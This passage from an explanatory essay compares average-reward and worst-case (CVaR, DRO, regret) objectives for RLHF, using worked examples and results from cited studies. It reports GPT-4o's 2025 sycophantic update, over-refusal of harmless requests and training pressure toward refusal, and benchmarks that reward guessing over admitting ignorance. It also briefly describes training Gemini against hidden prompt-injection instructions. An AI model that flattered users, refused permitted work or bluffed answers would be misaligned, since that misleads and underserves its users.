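The formula shows what each rule assumes, but the developer still has to choose β. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they acknowledge that the two can differ. If a developer kept them equal and switched off the KL penalty, the formula would give the minimum, the rule that Eisenstein and colleagues found inferior. The developer also has to choose the direction of the adjustment. Averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian way, instead of guarding against it, flips the signs in the formula, and at β = 1 the response then scores 0.81, more than the mean.

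The formula also does not help with errors that all the models share. If all ten models wrongly score a response 1, the entropic risk measure is 1 at every β.

### Label errors and outliers

Tail objectives can also magnify mistakes in the data. Suppose a developer scores 100 responses that all deserve a 6, but a labelling error gives one of them a score of −4. The average falls by 0.1, to 5.9. CVaR at 5% is the average of the lowest five scores, so it falls by 2, to 4. The error lowers CVaR 20 times as much as it lowers the average, a factor of 1/α, where α is the tail fraction (here 5%).

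*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026) analyses this effect when an adversary can flip some of the preference labels. It bounds how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns. The part of the bound due to ordinary sampling noise grows with 1/√α, and the part due to flipped labels grows with 1/α. At α = 5%, these parts are 4.5 and 20 times as large as for average reward. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. The bound assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows the maximum number of flipped labels. The paper's algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about.

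This problem affects worst cases over reward models less than worst cases over outcomes. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum reward across an ensemble of reward models still helped when a quarter of the labels were wrong, probably because random errors make the models disagree.

Runtian Zhai and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2021. They found that distributionally robust training of classifiers was unstable and did poorly on large real datasets, partly because it concentrated on outliers. Their method, DORO, discards the examples with the highest losses before it applies the worst-case objective. But the developer has to decide how many to discard. If 1% of the examples have wrong labels and another 1% come from a minority the model serves badly, both groups have high losses, and the method may discard examples from the minority it was meant to protect.

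### Regret instead of value

Some of these problems arise because the objective depends on how low a score is, even when no policy could have done better. An alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between a policy's reward and the reward of the best possible policy under the same reward function. If no model can score above 40 on a group, regret for that group is zero once the policy reaches 40, so training can move on to other groups. AdvPO similarly measures the policy against acceptable reference responses, so a reward function that scores everything low no longer counts as a bad case.

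Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use regret with an uncertainty set of reward functions. For each prompt, the true scores may differ from the reward model's scores r_i by at most δ in total. If π_i is the probability of response i, the worst-case value and the worst-case regret are

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i .$$

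The penalty in the worst-case value depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. Take three responses with scores of 3, 1 and 0, and let δ be 3:

| Probabilities of the three responses | Average score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 83%, 17%, 0% | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The policy with the best worst-case value splits its probability evenly between the first two responses, even though the reward model scores the first much higher. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret puts most, but not all, of its probability on the first. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even with inaccurate scores, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's.

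They tested the method on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and judged the results with a separate reward model that they did not use for training updates. The figures are each method's best improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Best improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
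| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Minimizing regret beat every alternative, and maximizing worst-case value performed worst. The ensembles also did worse than plain PPO, although Coste and colleagues found the opposite. A simpler version of the regret method, which gives a bonus to only one sampled response per prompt, scored 1.17, below PPO and GRPO, so the gain depends on how the developer implements the method.

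A developer who uses regret must still choose a budget, δ. As δ shrinks to zero, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. As δ grows, the best policy comes closer to giving every possible response equal probability, and most of those responses are nonsense. Wang and colleagues set the starting budget by comparing the training reward model with the stronger one on a few prompts, and increased it as the policy moved away from the original model. They also used the stronger model to tune the other settings. A developer who trains against its best reward model has no stronger one and would need human ratings instead.

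### Groups found automatically

Zheng and colleagues avoid group labels by learning the groups during training. They add a classifier to the critic, the network that predicts rewards, and train the classifier to split the responses into two groups whose rewards differ as much as possible. They then train the policy to maximize the average reward minus a multiple of the variance between the groups. They also relax the KL penalty for the harder group, which gives the policy more room to improve there.

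They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and asked people to compare its responses with those of a model trained by PPO with a KL penalty:

| Prompts | New method preferred | Tie | PPO preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Requests for help | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

These gains in overall quality suggest that the method is useful, but they don't show how much the worst-off users benefit, because the comparisons don't report results by group. The learned groups also may not correspond to any recognizable set of users or topics, since the classifier detects only differences in reward.

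Unlike group DRO, the variance penalty can also reward lowering one group's score when no other group gains. If two groups score 9 and 5, the average is 7 and the variance is 4. Lowering the first group's score to 5 reduces the average to 5 and the variance to zero, which raises the objective for any penalty weight above 0.5.

An easier approach, used by methods that track the worst data source, is to treat each source as a group. This needs no extra labels, but it assumes that the differences that matter to users match the boundaries between datasets.

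### Averaging also makes a choice

The strongest reply to the specification argument is that the average isn't neutral, because it weights people by their share of the data. Suppose policy A scores 10 with a majority of users and 0 with a minority, while policy B scores 7 with the majority and 6 with the minority. If the minority supplies 10% of the preference data, A has the higher average, 9.0 to 6.9. B has the higher average only if the minority supplies more than a third of the data.

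Training for average reward can fail to maximize the average among users, because the people who supply comparisons may not be representative of users. If the minority makes up 40% of users but supplies 10% of the data, training selects A, although B has the higher average among users, 6.6 to 6.0. Even Wang and colleagues, who take the worst case over reward functions, define the true reward as an average over the user population.

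Max-min training over user groups, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, would instead select B however small the minority was. This is attractive if the minority is 10% of users, but harder to defend if it is one user in a million, since everyone else would lose 3 points. As Sahu and Wells describe, its developers use expectation-maximization, so they do not need to label the groups by hand. This procedure alternates between estimating which group's preferences the data reflect and refitting each group's reward model. But someone still has to decide how many groups there are.

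Developers therefore choose whose interests count whichever objective they use. The argument that no one can specify the right worst case is more convincing against severe worst cases, where a badly chosen set does the most damage, than against mild ones. CVaR at 50% over all prompts protects against any kind of prompt becoming up to twice as common as it was in training, without the developer having to name the kinds. It magnifies a label error by a factor of at most 2, compared with 20 for CVaR at 5%, and its updates are only about 1.4 times as noisy as those for average reward.

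## The view that worst-case training costs too much capability

A developer who could optimize a tail objective, and who knew which worst cases to include, might still reject it because it could make the model less useful. The model might refuse requests it should answer, or lose some fluency or reasoning ability. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, write that methods aimed at undesired outputs typically lower average performance. Developers of large models may avoid tail objectives for this reason, though this is an inference. TMax's developers did drop a milder protection, the KL penalty, on similar grounds.

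### How a tail objective can favour refusal

Suppose that a refusal always scores 0. An answer scores 1 in 99.9% of cases, but in the other 0.1% it contains something harmful and scores −20. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, can favour either choice:

| Objective | Answering | Refusing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 0.979 | 0 | Answer |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.79 | 0 | Answer |
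| CVaR at 5% | 0.58 | 0 | Answer |
| CVaR at 1% | −1.1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Strict worst case | −20 | 0 | Refuse |

When α is at least 0.1%, the tail contains every failure, and answering has a CVaR of 1 − 0.021/α. This is zero at α = 2.1%, so answering has a higher CVaR than refusing above that level and a lower one below it. If failures have probability p and score −L, the two options have equal CVaR at α = p(1 + L).

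Developers rarely know p or L with any precision. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 independent tests can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, so the switch could be anywhere up to 6.3%. The score of −20 is also a judgement. A score of −5 would move the switch to 0.6%, and −100 would move it to 10.1%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no field seems to have a generally accepted procedure for choosing α, and note that energy researchers often use values from 10% down to 1%. In this example, answering scores better at 10% and refusing scores better at 1%.

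Average-reward training can also favour refusal if the penalty for failure is large enough, which in this example means a score below −999. CVaR at 1% leads to the same choice as an average in which a failure scores −2,099 instead of −20. The pressure to refuse therefore comes from the weight on rare failures, and a developer can create it with either objective.

The result also depends on whether CVaR applies to each prompt or to all prompts together. Suppose only one prompt in 100 carries this risk and the model always scores 1 on the others. If the model refuses the risky prompts, the worst 1% of all outcomes are refusals, so the pooled CVaR at 1% is 0. If it answers them, failures make up only a thousandth of the worst 1%, and the pooled CVaR is 0.979. The pooled objective favours refusing only when α is below 0.021%, whereas the per-prompt objective favours refusing once α falls below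 2.1%.

Models can also do something between answering fully and refusing. Suppose a cautious answer, which leaves out the risky details, always scores 0.7. It then has the highest CVaR at 1%, and choosing it lowers the average reward from 0.979 to 0.7, whereas refusing would lower it to 0. If training could make failures in full answers ten times rarer, their CVaR at 1% would rise to 0.79, and the full answer would again be the best choice. Worst-case training therefore makes the model much less useful only if the model has no good way to avoid failures except refusing.

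### Risk-averse training on small models

The first CVaR trial on language models was small. Chaudhary and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The prompts were the openings of real reviews, many of them negative, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward.

They introduced risk aversion gradually, so that the model would also learn from successful responses. They began with a model they had already fine-tuned on positive text. The training program used every response in each batch at first, then dropped a steadily growing share of the highest-scoring responses until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remained. For example, in a run of 100 steps with 100 responses per batch, α = 40% and a decline from step 30 to step 95, the program would use all 100 responses up to step 30, about 72 at step 60 and 40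 from step 95 onwards.

They then tested the models on the most negative prompts, those that scored −2.5 or less on the classifier:

| Training | Average score of continuations | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −2.47 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Here the text was a fixed set of positive reviews, so perplexity does not directly measure how natural the model's own writing is. Risk aversion raised perplexity from 44.3 to 47.4, which means that the model's typical probability for each word fell by about 6.5%. Ordinary RLHF had already raised perplexity by 4.7 compared with supervised fine-tuning, so the further increase of 3.1 was about two-thirds as large.

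The rise in perplexity is better established than the gain in score. With three training runs per method, the rise is about five times its standard error, while the gain is only about twice its own. The test also defines the tail by prompt rather than by response, so it shows that the model did better on difficult prompts, but not that rare failures became less common on ordinary ones.

On two other tasks, which rewarded continuing comments without toxic language, scores on the worst prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 for one and from 2.56 to 2.83 for the other. Word variety hardly changed. The risk-averse model's responses were about as long as the ordinary RLHF model's, and it did not resort to repeating a positive word.

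In a further test on the film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues varied α and measured the reward over 5,000 test samples, not just the worst prompts:

| α | Reward | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 30% | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 1.76 | 48.6 |

More risk aversion raised the average reward. This is surprising, because training that leaves out the best responses should not reach a higher average than training that counts them all. The likely explanation is that the standard objective maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, so another policy can earn more reward by drifting further from the reference model. The rise in perplexity fits this. The loss of predictive ability may therefore come partly from greater drift, which a developer could limit with a stronger penalty, rather than from the focus on bad outcomes.

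Chaudhary and colleagues also trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on the film reviews. Their method raised the score on the worst prompts from −1.51 with ordinary RLHF to −1.11, and perplexity from 22.1 to 23.0, or 4%. But they did only one run, and a 24-hour limit on computing time stopped it after 70% of the training data. To save memory, they also used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J towards a model about a fiftieth of its size. The run shows that the method can be used on a larger model, but it is weak evidence of how the loss of capability changes with model size.

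### One model with an adjustable risk level

Liu and colleagues addressed the problem of choosing α by letting the user set it after training. Their model takes α as an input along with the prompt. They froze the original parameters and added five small sets of new ones to the attention layers. A small network converts α into a weight for each set. They trained the model at α levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

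For comparison, they trained separate models at each fixed level with the method that Chaudhary and colleagues used. These models show what a low α gains and loses. Each was tested on the average score of its worst 20% and worst 80% of responses to each prompt:

| Task and model | α in training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding harm, Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
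| Avoiding harm, Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Avoiding toxic text, Pythia-2.8B | 10% | −0.100 | −0.081 |
| Avoiding toxic text, Pythia-2.8B | 90% | −0.287 | −0.089 |
| Positive film reviews, Pythia-2.8B | 10% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Positive film reviews, Pythia-2.8B | 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Only the film reviews show a trade-off. Averaged over five runs, training at 10% raised the score on the worst 20% of reviews by 0.37 and lowered the score on the worst 80% by 0.10. The gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, but the loss is smaller than its standard error, so it may be noise.

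On the other two tasks, the models trained at 10% did better on both measures. But the scores on those tasks measure only harm or toxicity, so they don't show that risk aversion left capability intact. A model that refused every request would presumably get a good harm score. Liu and colleagues also asked a larger model to rate the responses, but it rated them for safety, so this check has the same weakness. They warn that a low α can reduce helpfulness or diversity in low-risk uses such as creative writing.

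The adjustable model did about as well as the separate models. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 8.68 on the worst 20% and 9.44 on the worst 80%, compared with 8.63 and 9.42 for models trained specifically at those levels. It took moderately more time and memory to train than a model with a single fixed level. On Pythia-2.8B, 1,000 updates took 3.0 hours instead of 2.4, and peak memory rose from 43 to 49 GiB. Training five separate models would have taken about four times as long as training the adjustable one.

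A developer could use a low α for medical questions and a higher one for casual conversation, instead of losing the same amount of capability everywhere. But someone still has to choose α for each use. A user could also raise α to make the model less careful, so Liu and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes applications restrict users to a tested range.

### Sampling bad outputs more often

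Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce failures while keeping the average objective. They noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces bad outputs less often, so progress on the remaining failures slows.

The RePULSe method trains a second model to produce the first model's bad outputs. Training pushes the second model to give each response a probability proportional to its probability under the first model times a factor that grows exponentially as the reward falls. In the refusal example, with a factor of exp(−r/2), the second model would give the harmful answer 97% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the first model. RePULSe makes these outputs less likely under the first model and also applies the usual average-reward update to the first model's own responses.

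They first tested this on a single prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. With ordinary methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing it, and the average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

They then trained a 135-million-parameter model to write up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model to write up to 100, on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted a response as bad if its reward was below a cutoff that mostly caught clearly unacceptable text. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe achieved a higher average return (reward minus the KL penalty) than the alternatives, which included average-reward training with extra penalties for low scores. So the loss in average return from making failures rarer depends partly on the training method.

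RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step because it samples from two models. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. This did little harm in the main tests because strong KL penalties meant that training was nearly finished. With weaker penalties, RePULSe still beat methods that made the same number of updates, but it did much worse than methods that used the same computation to make twice as many. A developer whose model is still improving when the run ends would therefore lose more performance by making fewer updates.

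The method is also harder to use with a good starting model, because the second model learns from bad outputs and a well-trained model produces few. It also poses a safety risk, because the second model is deliberately trained to behave badly. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious harm if it leaked.

### Risk aversion about drift

A risk measure can also protect capability. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, a variant of DPO that applies a risk measure to the distance between the trained model and the reference model. An earlier variant, TDPO, penalizes the average drift from the reference model at each token. Ra-DPO replaces this average with CVaR or the entropic risk measure, to guard against large departures that an average could hide.

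On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, and on a dataset of conversations with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Ra-DPO generally drifted less than TDPO. It predicted which response people preferred about as well or better. Zhang and colleagues also compared the quality of the models' answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' responses:

| Method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
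| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 51.1% | 44.7% |
| TDPO, better version on each measure | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 52.1% | 55.7% |

Ra-DPO's raw win rates are at most 1.3 points above TDPO's, less than the uncertainty of about 1.8 points. Its clearest gain is the second version's 2.7 points on the length-adjusted measure. Risk aversion therefore does not have to make a model worse. However, the method guards against losing the reference model's abilities rather than against harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues say it may not be fully effective for tasks such as reducing toxic content. The results don't show whether training against harmful outcomes leads to refusal.

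### What safety training has cost

Safety training of larger models offers indirect evidence. It usually relies on examples or average reward rather than a tail objective, but it also aims to make rare, serious failures less frequent.

Refusing harmless requests is the best-known side effect. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on harmless prompts that look dangerous and on truly harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too. The models differ in many ways, so this correlation does not prove that a developer has to accept more refusals of harmless prompts to get more refusals of harmful ones.

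Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues took models that had already learned to reason at length and fine-tuned them on examples of safe behaviour. The models became safer but solved fewer reasoning problems. Examples that included step-by-step reasoning caused a smaller loss than short, direct refusals, but they also improved safety less.

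OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the safety of the response instead, and rewarded the model for being as helpful as the safety rules allowed. The model could, for instance, answer a chemistry question in general terms without giving dangerous details. OpenAI reports that this made the model safer on ambiguous requests, made its remaining failures less severe and increased its helpfulness. In the refusal example, this corresponds to adding the cautious answer that scores 0.7 and raising the −20 score.

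Google DeepMind reported that adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on attacks that earlier versions failed to resist, made attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeed less often without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email. Google trained the model to ignore these instructions and carry on with the user's task.

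This result is the strongest evidence from a large commercial model that protection against bad cases can come with little loss of capability, but it comes from the developer's own tests. The task is also unusually favourable, because the safe response and the useful one are the same. A model that ignores a hidden instruction can still summarize the email. For a borderline chemistry question, the safest response and the most useful one may differ, so the loss is likely to be larger.

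### Inherent costs and crude methods

The policy that maximizes average reward has, by definition, the highest possible average reward, so a policy that is optimal for the tail can at best equal it. If the two policies differ on borderline requests, a developer who chooses the tail policy gives up some average performance, and better training methods cannot remove this part of the cost.

Actual training runs do not reach the optimum, however, and much of the capability loss in the trials seems to come from crude methods. RePULSe improved the trade-off by finding bad outputs more efficiently. Liu and colleagues replaced the rule that discards all but the lowest-scoring responses with a learned threshold, which gave better scores at the same risk levels in most cases. In *Safety Tax* and OpenAI's report, the loss depended heavily on whether training taught the model to refuse or to give a safe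 and useful answer. Tail objectives therefore seem to reduce capability somewhat, but they do not inevitably produce a timid or much weaker model. The best methods need extra computation, and developers cannot predict the capability loss for a large model.

Nobody appears to have published a trial near frontier scale that would settle this question. The largest CVaR trial used a model with 8 billion parameters and measured harm but not helpfulness. The trials also did not test severe tails. Chaudhary and colleagues varied α between 20% and 40%, and Liu and colleagues between 10% and 90%. In the refusal example, answering is the better choice at all of these levels, so the published trials would probably not have detected the problem even if it is real. A convincing test would need α at or below 1% and separate measurements of reasoning, refusals of harmless requests and rare failures. It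 would also need a comparison with average-reward training using the same amount of computation.

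## The view that benchmarks and competition reward the average

Testing a worst-case objective near frontier scale would be expensive, and a developer would gain little publicly from a good result. Most published scores are averages, buyers and journalists compare models by those scores, and a developer that delays a release to remove rare failures may lose business to one that doesn't. If this view is right, developers would keep training for average reward even if worst-case objectives worked well. Companies have publicly described several of these pressures, but none appears to have given them as the reason for its training objective, so that link is an inference.

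### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds for any pass/fail scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

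"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and HLE (difficult exam questions). Nine score answers as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

The advantage of guessing adds up over a benchmark. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets 12 of them right. The model that guesses scores 72, and the one that abstains scores 60.

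A penalty for errors reverses the ranking. If each wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points. The guesser's total falls from 72 to −12, while the honest model still has 60. In general, an answer is worth giving when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t if the penalty is t/(1 − t). That makes the penalty 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

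*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes two ways benchmarks can affect a model. Developers may use scores to decide which model to release, and they may use a benchmark's questions and scoring rule as the reward in training. The second use directly pressures the model to guess. Suppose a model abstains on half its attempts at a question and guesses on the other half, with a 30% chance of being right. The mean reward is 0.15, so guesses score 0.15 above the mean on average and abstentions score 0.15 below it. Reinforcement learning then makes abstaining steadily rarer.

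But averaging does not cause this problem. Under pass/fail scoring, a guess earns 1 or 0 and an abstention always earns 0, so guessing never scores lower. No objective that rewards higher scores, including CVaR and the strict worst case, could rank abstaining above guessing.

Averaging matters only when wrong answers are penalized. With a 3-point penalty, a model trained on average reward should answer when it is more than 75% confident. If the developer instead applies CVaR at 5% to each question, the score for answering is 1 − 4f/0.05, where f is the chance of an error, and the model should answer only when it is more than 98.75% confident. As in the refusal example, average reward gives the same threshold if the penalty is raised, here to 79 points. The work of Kalai and colleagues is therefore good evidence that scoring rules discourage caution, but weaker evidence about why developers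 maximize averages.

### Success on every attempt

An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random. An agent that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest succeeds on 90% of attempts, and so does an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task.

| | Average success | Success on all eight of eight attempts | Success on the worst tenth of tasks |
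| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Agent B | 90% | 43% | 90% |

Agent B's 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced this measure as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 2% of them, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

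Several benchmarks from 2026 report such measures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. From each task's results they estimated the chance of succeeding 20 times in a row:

| Model | One attempt | 20 attempts in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
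| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, differing by less than the statistical uncertainty. But Astra is far more likely to repeat a success. Astra resembles Agent A, with many tasks that it almost always completes and many that it almost always fails, while Kimi K3 is closer to Agent B. A customer who saw only the averages would think the two models were about equally dependable.

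Coding benchmarks have similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models scored two to three times higher when they had to succeed on at least one of three attempts than when they had to succeed on all three. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet five more times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, and almost a quarter of the variation in recorded scores came from which run the benchmark had saved. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), on multi-stage analytical tasks, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also report the rate of success on every attempt.

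These measures mostly appear alongside the average rather than replacing it. Li and colleagues set out to measure reliability, but their main leaderboard ranks models by average success. They also trained the Qwen model for average success, using GRPO on their tasks with the pass/fail result as the reward, and announced that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on that measure.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built a broader set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One of their twelve measures scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails and 0 for one it passes half the time, so Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.64. Accuracy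 rose substantially over the two years, but consistency across runs improved little. Calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate) and compliance with rules improved more than consistency did.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for the measures that improved. If so, developers can improve reliability when they aim for it, and consistency has improved slowly partly because of a lack of interest. But consistency may also be harder to improve. The researchers publish their results on an interactive dashboard. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't obscure rare catastrophic failures.

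Success on every attempt is also a poor substitute for a worst-case objective. It favours Agent A, whereas group DRO would favour Agent B if the tenth of tasks that A always fails formed a group, such as all requests in one language. A developer optimising for success on all eight attempts would gain most from tasks the agent already completes most of the time. Raising the success rate on a task from 90% to 100% lifts its score from 43% to 100%, while raising it from 50% to 60% lifts the score from 0.4% to 1.7%. More leaderboards of this kind would make agents more dependable on familiar tasks but wouldn't necessarily help on the tasks they do worst on.

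### The April 2025 sycophancy update

Companies also judge their products by averages over users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

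Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

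An A/B test can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers it by 30 points for the other 2%. The average rises by 0.38 points, so the update looks like an improvement. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by user, so this may not be what happened. A more basic problem was that some of the people at risk probably enjoyed the flattery and gave it a thumbs-up. Their conversations would not have been among the worst rated, so CVaR on the same ratings would not have detected the harm either.

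OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. It now says it will treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. This is a worst-case rule for releases, but OpenAI did not announce any change from average reward in training.

### The competition argument

Critics of the industry, and some people within it, argue that competition makes developers likely to train for average reward. Buyers can easily compare published scores but have little way to compare rare failures, so a developer whose training lowers its average score may look worse even if its model is safer. The developer also bears only part of the harm that rare failures cause. Suppose a type of failure does $10 million of damage a year, and the developer loses $1 million of that through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. If preventing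 the failure would cost $3 million a year in extra training and delayed sales, prevention would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

This difference explains why a developer might give harm too little weight, but not why it would train for average reward. A developer that paid for all the damage could add a larger penalty for harm to the reward and still maximize the average. The argument that competition leads to average-reward training therefore depends more on published scores and on delay.

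*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of delay on several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

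Consider two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning this way gives the rival almost s − Δ on average, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The rival will cut its own safety to win if

$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

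The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. With e = 0.5, this limit is 0.4 for a lead of 0.2 and 0.2 for a lead of 0.1. If the teams mind losing so little that e is 0.2 or less, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or raising the enmity between them (e) can make a disaster more likely. So can giving teams more information about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. If this carries over to language models, public leaderboards may add to the pressure to take risks, since they let every developer see how close its rivals are.

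The model fits the present market poorly. It has a single winner, whereas several companies sell language models at once and a company that falls behind can recover. It also assumes that each unit of safety gained means a unit of capability lost, which may not be true for tail objectives.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a less mathematical version of the argument in 2019, when they worked with OpenAI. They warned that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all of them took more care but would lose out by doing so alone. They also identified forces that push companies to invest more in safety, including customers, liability law and regulation.

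### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave the same reason for rewriting its own safety rules. Under its earlier policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do:

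| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
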